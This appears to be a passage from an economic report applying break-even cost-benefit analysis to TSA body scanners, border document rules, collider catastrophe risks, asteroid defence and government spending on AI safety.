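The scanners therefore break even if they prevent the loss of one A320 every 6.38 years, a break-even reduction of 0.157 successful bombings a year. The third column below shows TSA's results for all five aircraft, and the fourth repeats the calculation using only the agency's cost estimate for 2015 to 2017, $235.56 million a year.

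| Aircraft | Loss ($ million) | Years per attack prevented, 2008–2017 cost | Years per attack prevented, 2015–2017 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbus A380 | 4,811 | 23.5 | 20.4 |
| Boeing 777-200 | 2,791 | 13.6 | 11.8 |
| Boeing 737-800 | 1,434 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| Airbus A320 | 1,305 | 6.4 | 5.5 |
| Boeing 737-700 | 1,075 | 5.3 | 4.6 |

The later cost is better for deciding whether to keep the scanners. By the end of 2014, TSA had already spent about two-thirds of the ten-year total, and no decision in 2016 could recover that money. The ten-year average is also lower because the agency had few scanners in the first two years. The timing supports the complaint in Mercatus Center's *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology*, a comment on the proposed rule, that TSA used its analysis to justify a choice it had already made.

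The choice of aircraft affects the break-even rate more than the choice of cost estimate. The least demanding rate, one attack prevented every 23.5 years, applies only if every bomber boards an A380, which TSA lists among aircraft typically used for international travel. An analyst could instead weight the scenarios by likelihood. If nine attacks in ten hit a 737-700 and the tenth hit an A380, the average loss would be $1.45 billion and the scanners would have to prevent one attack every 7.1 years.

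### Whether the scanners meet the threshold

TSA did not say whether it expects the scanners to prevent that many attacks. Some commenters argued that the scanners could not, because no terrorist had carried out a successful attack from a US airport since September 2001, even before the scanners were introduced. TSA replied that the lack of attacks supports the opposite conclusion. But airports had hardly any scanners before 2009, so the scanners cannot explain the lack of attacks in earlier years.

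The absence of successful bombings in the seven years from September 2001, treated here as the period without scanners, is only weak evidence against the scanners. The following estimates assume that successful bombings would occur at random but at a steady rate. If scanners stop every bomb that would otherwise destroy an A320, they break even at a baseline of 0.157 bombings a year, and the chance of seeing none in seven years at that rate is 33%. If they stop half, the break-even baseline doubles and the chance falls to 11%. If they stop a quarter, the chance is about 1%. The record is therefore plausible at the break-even rate only if the scanners are very effective. TSA treats its information on effectiveness as classified, so outsiders cannot tell how effective they are. The threat may also have grown since 2008.

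TSA cites four plots from 2001 to 2012 as evidence of that threat, including bombs hidden in a shoe, in underwear and in printer cartridges. All four originated abroad, and TSA acknowledges in a footnote that its scanners would not have been in place to detect the devices in such cases. The shoe and underwear bombers also failed to destroy their aircraft, but the break-even calculation assumes that every bomb kills everyone on board. If half of all bombs would fail, the scanners have to stop twice as many attempts to break even, or one every 3.2 years for an A320.

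According to TSA, several commenters critical of the scanners cited a study which found that scanners would have to prevent more than one attack every two years to break even. At TSA's cost estimate, that would imply a loss of at most $409 million per attack, less than half the loss in TSA's lowest-loss scenario. The study must therefore have assumed a higher cost, a smaller loss or bombs that often fail. Another commenter cited an analysis that required scanners to prevent two or three attacks on the scale of September 11 every year. At TSA's cost estimate, this would imply a loss of roughly $70 million to $100 million per attack, about the price of one Boeing 737.

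*Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (Harper, Mueller and Stewart, 2013), a comment from the libertarian think tank Cato Institute, concluded that scanners reduce risk by far too little to justify their costs, even if they work well. TSA's main answer to such critics was that they counted only direct losses. An attack also spreads fear, keeps people from flying and slows the economy, and TSA left these effects out of its own calculation because it could not measure them.

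The same analysis can also give a break-even loss per attack. If scanners prevent one attack every 50 years, each attack would have to cause $10.2 billion in losses for the scanners to break even. The direct loss of an A320 is $1.3 billion, so indirect losses would have to be about $8.9 billion. Economists could at least debate whether destroying one airliner would do that much damage.

### Travel documents at the land border

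Before 2008, US and Canadian citizens could often enter the United States by land on an oral declaration of citizenship. From June 2009, the Western Hemisphere Travel Initiative required most of them to show a passport or another approved document. *Documents Required for Travelers Departing From or Arriving in the United States* (Department of Homeland Security and Department of State, 2008) estimates the cost at land and sea borders at $314 million a year, using a 7% discount rate.

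A false identity could help with almost any kind of plot, so no single scenario represents what this rule might prevent. LaTourrette and Willis, who analysed an earlier version of the land rule, therefore used a model of terrorism risk across the whole country. Risk Management Solutions, which built the model, supplies insurers and sponsors the RAND centre that did the analysis. Twice a year, the company asks experts about terrorists' intentions and capabilities. It combines their answers with physical models of dozens of types of attack on several thousand targets.

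The model's standard estimate for an average year was 450 deaths, about 8,350 injuries and $1.3 billion of damage to property and business. At $3 million per death, the deaths come to $1.35 billion. Valuing the more serious injuries, of which there were 1,230, at $79,000 each adds about $0.1 billion. Together with the damage to property and business, this makes the expected loss about $2.75 billion a year. LaTourrette and Willis estimated that the rule cost $360 million a year, so it had to remove 13% of the risk to break even.

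They then halved and doubled the estimated risk and tried other ways of valuing deaths and injuries. The required reduction ranged from 3.5% to 35%. These are not firm upper and lower limits, because LaTourrette and Willis chose to halve and double the risk for want of a better measure of its uncertainty. The government used the same method for the land part of the final rule and published these required reductions:

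| Valuation of deaths and injuries | Low risk | Standard risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical costs and lost work | 27% | 14% | 6.8% |
| Willingness to pay, $3 million per death | 21% | 10% | 5.2% |
| Quality of life, $3 million per death | 18% | 8.8% | 4.4% |
| Willingness to pay, $6 million per death | 14% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| Quality of life, $6 million per death | 11% | 5.5% | 2.8% |

The 10% reduction needed to break even is measured against all the terrorism risk in the model, which includes attacks by domestic groups. Document checks at the land border can affect only the part that involves people crossing there under a false identity or citizenship. If that part is a fifth of the total, the rule has to eliminate half of it, and if it is less than a tenth, the rule cannot break even on security alone.

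The model covers only losses that commercial insurers normally pay for, so the figures also omit potentially large losses involving government buildings, victims who are not at work and wider economic disruption. Including them would lower the required reduction. However, LaTourrette and Willis warn that the cost estimate may miss a decline in trade with Canada and Mexico, and counting that decline would raise the required reduction.

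Shorter queues could matter more than any of these. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of State estimated that standard documents and electronic readers might save travellers time worth up to $2.4 billion between 2009 and 2018, at a 7% discount rate. At the same rate, the rule's total cost was $2.7 billion. With the full saving, security benefits would have to cover only about an eighth of the cost, and a required reduction of 10% would fall to little more than 1%. The departments also suggested a net benefit of up to $0.9 billion. That implies a cost of only $1.5 billion, so they appear to have subtracted something other than the rule's full cost.

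### One rule, many thresholds

LaTourrette and Willis also calculated a break-even threshold for the same border rule using only one scenario, the detonation of a nuclear device. The model contains 740 versions of this attack, with losses from $2 billion to $625 billion and an average of $42 billion. For this calculation they used a cost of $425 million a year, and found that the rule breaks even if it prevents one detonation causing the average loss every 100 years. The threshold is one every 1,400 years for the largest loss and one about every five years for the smallest.

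An agency can make its rule look worthwhile by choosing a catastrophic scenario, a critic can make it look less so by choosing a minor one, and both calculations may be correct. Readers have to check whether the rule could plausibly stop the chosen attack and how likely that attack is compared with the others. LaTourrette and Willis recommend using a single scenario only for measures that target a particular weapon or protect a particular kind of place. Body scanners fit that description much better than passports do.

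### Attackers who change their plans

Terrorists can respond to a scanner by giving up, switching to another weapon or attacking somewhere else. The baseline probability is therefore the chance of an attack if terrorists know that the policy is absent, and an analyst cannot take it directly from the attack record for years when the policy was in force.

One commenter told TSA that scanners would only redirect attacks to other places. TSA answered that the existence of other targets should not stop it from protecting air travel. This may be a fair statement of the agency's legal duty, but it leaves a gap in the calculation. If preventing one attack leads to another, the benefit is only the difference between the two losses:

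years per attack prevented = (L − s × M) ÷ C

Here L is the loss at the protected target, s is the share of thwarted attackers who strike elsewhere, M is the loss they cause there, and C is the yearly cost of the policy. For the A320, L is $1,304.6 million and C is $204.57 million. If half of the thwarted bombers attack a crowd instead and each attack kills 60 people, a loss of $546 million, the scanners have to prevent one airliner bombing every 5.0 years to break even, instead of one every 6.4 years. If all of them switch and each attack kills 100 people, the scanners have to prevent one every 1.9 years. If all of them switch and each attack causes as much loss as the airliner bombing would have, the scanners never break even.

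Attackers can also switch to another airport. TSA had about 793 scanners at nearly 157 of the 460 airports it regulates, and one commenter pointed out that a bomber could look for a checkpoint without one. TSA said it puts scanners where the risk is higher. This makes sense with a limited budget, but visible gaps in coverage still reduce the number of attacks the scanners prevent.

Deterrence adds to the policy's benefits. TSA quotes Andrew Morral and Brian Jackson of RAND, who argue that radiation detectors at ports could be worth their cost without ever finding anything, if they discourage smugglers from trying. The scanners' benefits should likewise include the bombings they deter. But a deterred attack leaves no more trace than one nobody planned, so this argument can support almost any security measure.

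LaTourrette and Willis use total risk, but this accounts for displacement only if someone estimates the total after attackers have adapted. The break-even calculation uses only the total before the rule takes effect.

### All US homeland security spending

Mueller and Stewart applied the method to the whole increase in US homeland security spending after 2001, which was $75 billion a year. The increase breaks even if it averts 750 attacks a year costing $100 million each.

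The number of attacks that the spending must avert to break even is inversely proportional to the loss per attack. If every attack destroyed an A320, at the loss TSA assigns to it, the spending would have to avert more than one a week. At $10 billion per attack, it would have to avert 7.5 a year, and at $42 billion, the average loss from a nuclear detonation in the insurers' model, nearly two a year. The requirement falls to one every eight years only at the model's maximum loss of $625 billion. The spending is therefore very hard to justify by small and medium-sized attacks, so its defenders have to rely on extreme attacks, indirect losses many times larger than the direct ones, or benefits unrelated to terrorism.

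TSA answered critics of its scanners by arguing that risk may be low because of deterrence and other security efforts, so a small number of attacks does not prove that the spending is wasted. That argument applies here too. It is a good reason not to treat today's attack rate as the baseline, but it doesn't show that the baseline would be anywhere near 57 destroyed airliners a year.

A verdict on the total is also weak evidence about any one measure. The scanners cost less than 0.3% of the $75 billion and could be worth keeping even if most of the rest were not. A few very effective measures could also justify the total despite many poor ones.

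### Cyber incident reporting

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents and ransom payments to the government. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency proposed the detailed rules in *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024). The proposal lists 25 tables, including one that summarises losses from past cyber incidents, but none is a break-even table.

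The law gave CISA 18 months from the proposal to finish the rule, but Bloomberg Law's *Cyber Agency Pushes Data Breach Reporting Final Rule to 2026* (2025) reported that the agency had moved the date to May 2026. The final version was still pending in September 2026, and the law firm Covington expected changes after a series of public meetings, according to its *CISA town halls signal key cyber rule changes ahead* (2026).

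Industrial Cyber's *CISA proposes cyber incident reporting rules under CIRCIA to strengthen US cybersecurity* puts the proposed rule's cost at $244.6 million a year, with 316,244 organisations potentially affected. The rule would roughly break even if it prevented about 24 $10 million incidents a year, or one $1 billion incident every four years. The benefit has to come from warning other organisations in time, because a report cannot undo the incident it describes. Attackers may then change their methods, which would shorten the useful life of each warning.

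### Publishing a threshold without judging it

Neither TSA nor the departments that wrote the border rule, Homeland Security and State, compared their thresholds with an estimate of what the rule would achieve. The two departments wrote that they lacked the data to quantify the risk reduction. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security and Department of State* (2008), a review by Congress's audit office, noted the break-even analysis and confirmed that the departments had followed the required procedures, but did not discuss whether the rule would reach the threshold.

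The evidence in these analyses is weaker than the arithmetic. Mercatus Center's *Air-Sea Biometrics*, an evaluation of another Homeland Security rule, gave the data one point out of five for verifiability because much of it was unavailable and the department had to rely on assumptions. The evaluation did find the break-even model well supported by the economic literature.

LaTourrette and Willis suggest estimating how much a rule reduces risk by evaluating it after it takes effect, simulating it, or asking experts. Only the first method provides empirical evidence, and it may take many years because large attacks are so rare. They add that a rule that fails the break-even test may still be worth having if it limits an irreversible catastrophe, because an average can make the worst outcomes hard to see. An agency that relies on this argument should say so, because it in effect gives the worst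 outcomes extra weight.

Secrecy does not justify leaving out the judgement. Harper and colleagues argue that an agency can publish a cost-benefit analysis without revealing technical details or information about threats. TSA knows from its own tests how often scanners and metal detectors miss a bomb, and it receives intelligence about plots. It could use both to say whether it believes scanners prevent the loss of at least one A320 every six years, and how confident it is, while keeping the test results and intelligence classified.

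## Particle accelerators and asteroids

When the possible loss is all of humanity, the break-even probability can be smaller than one in ten million a year. Richard Posner, a US federal judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, worked with similarly small probabilities in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). One of his examples was a particle accelerator that might have created a tiny risk of extinction. Another was asteroid strikes, an existing risk that governments pay to reduce.

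### The feared accident at Brookhaven

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory, began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. Some people feared that a collision could create a strangelet, a clump of matter containing "strange" quarks as well as the two kinds found in ordinary nuclei. A dangerous strangelet would absorb nearby nuclei and convert them into more strange matter, until the Earth became a sphere about 100 metres across. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the worry spread even though the physicist Frank Wilczek, who had raised the possibility of strangelets, called a disaster "not plausible".

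A disaster would require a chain of five unlikely facts, which Kent (2003) lists in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. Stable strange matter must exist, some strangelets must be stable with a negative charge, and the collider must be able to make one. The strangelet must then survive the collisions that slow it down, and fuse with nuclei in a runaway reaction. Physicists generally accept the theoretical arguments that such strangelets don't exist and that RHIC couldn't make them. Kent finds the rest of the chain plausible if those arguments are wrong.

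Two teams also used collisions in nature to derive upper limits on the risk. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, written for Brookhaven, Robert Jaffe and three other physicists relied on the Moon's survival under bombardment from space. At the European laboratory CERN, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) used the observed rate of exploding stars in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* The last column below multiplies each ten-year limit by a world population of six billion.

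| Upper limit on the risk | Over ten years | Per year | Expected deaths at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN, rapid destruction | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 500 million | 120 |
| CERN, very slow destruction | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 5 million | 12,000 |
| Brookhaven, most favourable assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 1 in 500 billion | 0.12 |
| Brookhaven, intermediate assumptions | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 5 million | 12,000 |
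| Brookhaven, least favourable assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 60,000 |

### Posner's price for extinction

Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion. *Anti-Prognostication* (Stone, 2005) explains that he doubled the six billion people then alive, as a crude allowance for future generations, and valued each life at $50,000. He used a value far below the $7 million he cites for a US worker because that figure comes from rich countries and from studies of much larger risks, and he thinks people care disproportionately little about very small ones. He meant the $600 trillion estimate to be conservative, and other ways of valuing extinction give far higher totals.

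In *The Big One*, a long review of the book, Parson (2007) finds this discount unconvincing. People pay less to avoid a smaller risk, but that is no reason to lower the value of a life as well. They also tend to overestimate some tiny risks, especially unfamiliar or dreaded ones. According to Parson, Posner applies the discount only to risks below one in a million. This is awkward for a break-even analysis because the analyst has to fix the loss before knowing the probability, but under Posner's rule the loss depends on the probability.

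RHIC cost $600 million to build and $130 million a year to run, with a planned life of ten years. Spread over those years at Posner's 3% discount rate, construction adds about $70 million a year, for a total of $200 million. Posner guessed that the research was worth $250 million a year, which leaves a net benefit of $50 million if there is no risk. The risk that would cancel this benefit is

break-even risk = yearly net benefit ÷ loss = $50 million ÷ $600 trillion ≈ 1 in 12 million a year

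Posner guessed that the risk was one in 10 million a year, so RHIC narrowly failed the cost-benefit test. In his calculation, including this risk turns a net benefit of $400 million over ten years into a net loss of $100 million. But his guess lies between the two teams' upper limits, so it is not a best estimate. At CERN's main limit, the expected loss is only $1.2 million a year.

The threshold is also very sensitive to the other inputs. In a chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Posner calls the $250 million benefit estimate a "wild guess" and suspects it is too high. If the benefits were only $200 million, RHIC would not be worth building even if it posed no risk. Parson thinks others might argue for $1 billion, which would raise the break-even risk to one in 750,000. With benefits of $250 million, a more conventional value of life would make the loss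 40 to 100 times larger and lower the break-even risk to between one in 480 million and one in 1.2 billion.

Posner's calculation, like TSA's ten-year average for body scanners, includes money already spent. Closing RHIC in 2004 would have saved only the running costs. Continuing to run it had a net benefit of $120 million a year and a break-even risk of one in 5 million, twice Posner's guess. Stone reports that Posner favoured closing RHIC at least temporarily, but by Posner's own figures it should have stayed open.

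### How small a risk is small enough

Kent asks how improbable a catastrophe must be for an experiment to go ahead, a question he says nobody had seriously examined. During the development of the atomic bomb, the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly decided that he would stop the first tests if the chance of a global catastrophe was greater than three in a million. Hans Bethe, who worked on the problem at the time, later suggested that Compton had invented the number.

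Kent starts with expected deaths. CERN's main limit, a one in 50 million chance of killing everyone, allows up to 120. He argues that nobody would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people, and because people usually dislike large gambles, he considers the small chance of killing everyone at least as bad as those certain deaths. Álvaro de Rújula, who led the CERN team, called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. But every expected-value calculation multiplies a probability by a loss, so anyone who accepts break-even analysis has to accept Kent's multiplication. The Brookhaven team originally said that a limit of one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the remark after Kent criticised it.

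An upper limit can show that a risk is below the break-even risk, but not that it is above it. CERN's limit of one in 500 million is below the break-even risk of one in 12 million, so RHIC passes the break-even test if the limit is sound. Brookhaven's intermediate limit of one in 5 million is above the break-even risk, but the true risk could still be zero. Kent would treat a limit as the true risk when it is the only evidence of safety, which puts the burden of proof on the experimenters.

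He also derives much stricter standards from British policy on radioactive waste, which does not accept more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of killing about five people. Scaled up to the death of the whole world population, the same standard allows a risk of about one in 10¹⁵ a year. If the 10¹⁷ people who might live in the future count equally, it allows one in 10²².

These risks are calculated without counting the value of the experiment, so they are not break-even risks. At a risk of one in 10¹⁵ and $7 million per life, the expected loss among people now alive is about $42 a year, although including Kent's count of future people would raise it to $700 million. Kent concedes that the objection about benefits is partly fair, since research might lead to discoveries that save many lives.

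Some officials at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk of extinction from an asteroid, roughly one in a billion a year. The test also ignores benefits. Kent objects that one danger does not justify adding another that is easy to avoid.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

CERN's limit is about 40 times lower than RHIC's break-even risk, but this margin holds only if CERN's argument is sound. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that argument. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is 0.3%.

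The total risk then depends on how likely a disaster is if the argument is flawed:

| Yearly chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Total risk per year | Expected loss per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 330,000 | $1.8 billion | Fails |
| 1 in 37,000 | 1 in 12 million | $50 million | Breaks even |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 200 million | $3 million | Passes |

Lowering CERN's calculated limit from one in 500 million to one in a trillion would not change the result in either of the first two rows, because the limit contributes almost nothing to them. The decision depends on the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, and Ord and colleagues think we have very little idea what that chance is.

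RHIC's safety case had a flaw. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that all observers live on planets that have survived, however dangerous the universe is. Their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion a year, so the flaw was harmless. A safety argument can contain a mistake without the danger being real, which is a reason to favour the lower rows of the table.

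Ord and colleagues apply the same reasoning to CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC). If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and the safety argument has a one in 10,000 chance of being seriously flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be under 0.15%. They say nobody has made a case for a figure that low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the LHC. No human argument is reliable enough to justify that much confidence.

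A critic could object that this reasoning would forbid almost everything, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause disaster, so the risks cancel out. Physicists could at least describe a mechanism by which strangelets might destroy the world. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the same objection, known as "Pascal's mugging", is irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny.

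### The evidence from cosmic rays

The physicists' main reply is that similar collisions have long occurred in nature. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, including some heavy nuclei. They have been hitting the Moon's surface for billions of years because it has no atmosphere to block them. According to CERN's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008), the energies are comparable to those in human experiments or higher, and the Moon's survival shows that such collisions are safe. This argument relies much less on theories about strangelets, so errors in those theories would weaken it less.

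The argument from the Moon's survival still needs some assumptions. Cosmic rays hit the Moon very fast, so a strangelet created by the impact would be moving fast and would probably break up before it stopped. RHIC's beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. Dar and colleagues calculated that the Moon's survival alone limits the risk only to about one in a thousand over five years of running.

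They therefore turned to collisions between cosmic rays in open space, some of which would produce slow strangelets. These would end up in newly formed stars and make them explode, and astronomers see too few explosions for this to happen often. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent identifies assumptions in such arguments that could fail, but says the theoretical case for safety still holds.

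In a note added in 2015, Kent also explains that survival can be weak evidence of safety. Brookhaven's limits correspond to a risk at which the Moon would be expected to meet one dangerous strangelet in its lifetime, which would give it a 37% chance of surviving. The limits would have to be three times higher to exclude every risk that gives the Moon more than a 5% chance of survival. RHIC's own record is even weaker evidence, because if the annual risk were one in 10 million, as Posner guessed, ten safe years would be 99.9999% likely.

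Several independent arguments are more reassuring than one. Ord and colleagues praise a 2008 study of black holes at the LHC by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, which has three layers of argument. Theory implies that small black holes would quickly evaporate. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and the Earth would already have survived charged ones that cosmic rays produced and that got stuck inside it. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

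If each layer had a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors were independent, the chance of all three being wrong would be one in a million. If disaster then had a one in 1,000 chance of occurring, the total risk would be one in a billion. Independence is hard to achieve, since one mistake in basic physics could undermine several layers, but a layered argument is a much better answer to Ord and colleagues than another very small number from a single calculation.

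### Asteroids and inverse cost-benefit analysis

For asteroids, Posner used "inverse cost-benefit analysis", which infers a probability from what the government spends. He divides yearly spending against a catastrophe by the loss the catastrophe would cause. For example, spending $1 billion a year to prevent a loss of $100 billion implies a yearly probability of 1%. If independent estimates of the probability are much higher, he takes this as a sign that society is spending too little.

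When Posner was writing, NASA spent about $4 million a year on mapping large asteroids. Dividing this by $600 trillion gives an implied yearly probability of one in 150 million. An asteroid 10 kilometres across, which could wipe out humanity, hits the Earth about once every 50 to 100 million years. Posner uses a yearly chance of one in 75 million, so the implied probability was half his estimate and the spending looked roughly right.

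The result is very different for a smaller asteroid. Posner also considered an impact that kills 1.5 billion people and has a yearly probability of one in 250,000. At $2 million per life, the loss is $3 quadrillion and the expected loss is $12 billion a year. Dividing the same $4 million by the $3 quadrillion loss gives an implied probability of about one in 770 million, roughly 3,000 times lower than the estimate. NASA's survey helped against both sizes of asteroid, so its cost can't be used to infer how likely anyone thought either impact was.

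NASA now spends far more. Its *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) includes $304 million for planetary defence, of which $266 million is for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope that will search for asteroids. A House committee's bill would give the telescope $284 million the following year, according to the American Geophysical Union (AGU 2026). Compared with a loss of $600 trillion, $304 million implies odds of one in 2 million, about 75 times the earlier figure.

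The estimated risk has moved in the opposite direction. Boslough (2019), in *Uncertainty and Risk at the Catastrophe Threshold*, puts the current risk from 10-kilometre asteroids at zero, because astronomers would already have found one on a collision course. Large comets are still a danger. NASA is paying to look for smaller objects, and much of the money is for building the telescope. It plans to cut planetary defence spending from $346 million in 2027 to $81 million in 2028, so the implied probability would fall by about three-quarters in a year without any change in the danger.

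### What the spending achieves

Posner's formula, C ÷ L, also gives the break-even reduction. NASA's $4 million was therefore worth spending if it lowered the yearly chance of a $600 trillion impact by at least one in 150 million. That reduction equals the probability of the impact only if the spending removes the entire risk. Mapping asteroids can't do that without a way to deflect them, and Parson wrote in 2007 that nobody was working on one.

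Posner warns that the implied probability is "just a clue". Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and has a 10% chance of happening, and that spending $1 billion cuts the expected loss from $10 billion to $500 million. The spending implies a probability of only 1%, a tenth of the actual figure, so the budget seems much too small, but spending another $1 billion to remove the last $500 million of expected loss would be a waste.

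Parson makes the point more generally. Suppose that each 1% increase in spending lowers the remaining risk, p, by a%. An extra dollar is worth spending as long as

C ÷ L < a × p

Posner's comparison of C ÷ L with p is therefore correct only if a is 1. For the 10-kilometre asteroid, p × L is $8 million a year. NASA's $4 million was too little if a was 1, about right if 0.5, and too much if 0.1. If no amount of spending would help, the right amount is zero, however likely the impact is.

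Officials may also spend little on a risk they believe is serious. Posner mentions that politicians have short terms in office, that governments hope other countries will pay, and that busy officials ignore risks that seem remote. In the extreme case of strangelets, Posner said nobody was spending anything to prevent a disaster, which implies a probability of zero. Parson points out that counting $1 million a year for safety reviews and delays would raise the implied probability to one in 600 million, although nobody's beliefs would have changed.

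It can also be unclear which spending to include. Posner compared $2 billion a year of US spending on biodefence with an attack costing $1 quadrillion, which implies odds of one in 500,000. Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* argues for including intelligence, military operations and medical research, and guesses that the implied odds would then be between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. Those odds would mean counting $100 billion to $1 trillion a year as protection against a single kind of attack, even though governments and companies would do much of this work anyway.

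### A separate argument for each risk

Parson agrees with Posner that these dangers deserve more attention, but finds that Posner's conclusions rest on "ad hoc arguments specific to each risk". Posner claims to have a common method, but he abandons it for bioterrorism and argues about police powers and civil liberties. For climate change, he proposes an emissions tax without comparing its cost with the damage it would prevent.

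Parson doubts that the method can settle the question for the collider. The only obvious way to reduce the risk is to stop the research, and he thinks people will decide whether to do that according to how much they value knowledge and caution. His criticism of the numbers is hard to dispute. Reasonable changes to the assumed benefits and value of life move RHIC's break-even risk from one in 750,000 to one in 1.2 billion, a 1,600-fold range, before anyone has estimated the probability of a disaster.

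Parson considers asteroids much better suited to cost-benefit analysis, because astronomers can estimate how often they strike and the decision is mainly about paying for public safety. Posner estimated the expected loss from an impact that would kill 1.5 billion people at $12 billion a year. An extra $100 million a year in spending would have needed to remove less than 1% of that risk to break even, and engineers and astronomers could have judged whether a particular telescope or deflection programme would achieve that.

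## Public spending on AI safety

Unlike with asteroids, governments have no record of past AI catastrophes to use when deciding how much to spend on AI safety. Economists and philosophers have still tried to estimate how much is worth spending, mostly using the same value of a statistical life (VSL) that agencies use for road safety. This spending covers research on making AI systems do what their developers intend, on understanding how they work, and on the institutions that govern them.

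### A package against three catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, propose that the US government fund a ten-year package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They count an event as a global catastrophe if it kills at least five billion people. Their itemised costs come to $319.6 billion, which they round up to "less than $400 billion":

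| Measure | Cost over ten years ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Vaccines, protective equipment and other biodefence | 176.4 |
| A national network to detect new pathogens in water and wastewater | 122.4 |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | 0.8 |
| Reducing the risk of nuclear war | up to 10 |
| AI safety and governance | up to 10 |

The baseline combines Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for AI, 5% for nuclear war and 3% for engineered pandemics. Together these give a 17% chance of catastrophe in a century, or about 1.85% in a decade if the risk is constant. Ord's 10% for AI is the chance of an existential catastrophe, which could include a permanent loss of human control that leaves most people alive. Treating all of it as a chance of mass death probably overstates the baseline somewhat.

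Shulman and Thornley then assume that the package lowers the ten-year risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, and calculate the benefit to Americans:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five billion of fewer than nine billion people, so each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in it.
2. With 330 million Americans, a cut of 0.1 points saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
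3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If all the benefit comes at the end of the decade, discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

The package's benefits therefore exceed its $400 billion cost. About 80% of the benefits, or $517 billion, go to Americans already alive, and this share alone exceeds the cost, even ignoring benefits to future generations.

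The weak point is the assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley don't derive. They ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit the evidence about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar and think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate.

A break-even calculation doesn't require either number. All break-even figures in this section are this report's own calculations. The thresholds below come from scaling down the benefits Shulman and Thornley estimate until they equal $400 billion.

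| How the benefit is valued | Benefit of a 0.1-point cut | Break-even reduction over ten years | Share of the 1.85% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7 million per life, 7% discount rate | $646 billion | 0.062 points | 3.3% |
| The same, counting only Americans alive today | $517 billion | 0.077 points | 4.2% |
| $100,000 per year of healthy life, 7% discount rate | $412 billion | 0.097 points | 5.2% |
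| $11.8 million per life, 3% discount rate | $1,610 billion | 0.025 points | 1.3% |

In the first row, the package breaks even if it prevents a catastrophe in about one in 1,600 of those imagined worlds. The third row has almost no margin, so someone who values a year of good health at $100,000 and thinks the package reduces the risk by slightly less than 0.1 percentage points should reject it.

### What the package hides

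The threshold for the whole package is of little use for judging AI safety spending, which accounts for at most $10 billion of the cost. On the assumptions in the first row, $10 billion breaks even if it lowers the risk over the decade by 0.0015 percentage points, or one in 65,000. Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI per century is equivalent to about 1.05% per decade, so the spending has to remove only about 0.15% of that risk to break even.

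Nearly all the money goes to biological measures, and the case for them doesn't depend on extinction forecasts either. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. The biological measures cost about $30 billion a year, so they break even if they lower the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.19 percentage points. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, so the measures would have to prevent roughly one in five, which Shulman and Thornley think is easily achievable.

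The three parts therefore need separate evidence. The biological measures could justify their cost through their benefits in ordinary pandemics, even if the AI research achieved nothing. The AI research could also be an excellent investment even if most of the package was wasteful.

### Jones's rule of thumb

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Stanford economist Charles Jones gives a simpler argument for much larger sums. He starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a statistical life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of US GDP per head. If the risk would materialise at some point in the next 20 years, removing it would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year over that period. This figure still has to be multiplied by the effectiveness of the spending.

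The same rule gives a break-even reduction. In January 2026, Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, put US GDP per head at about $86,000. One per cent of that is $860, and

$860 ÷ $10 million = 0.000086, or 0.0086 percentage points a year

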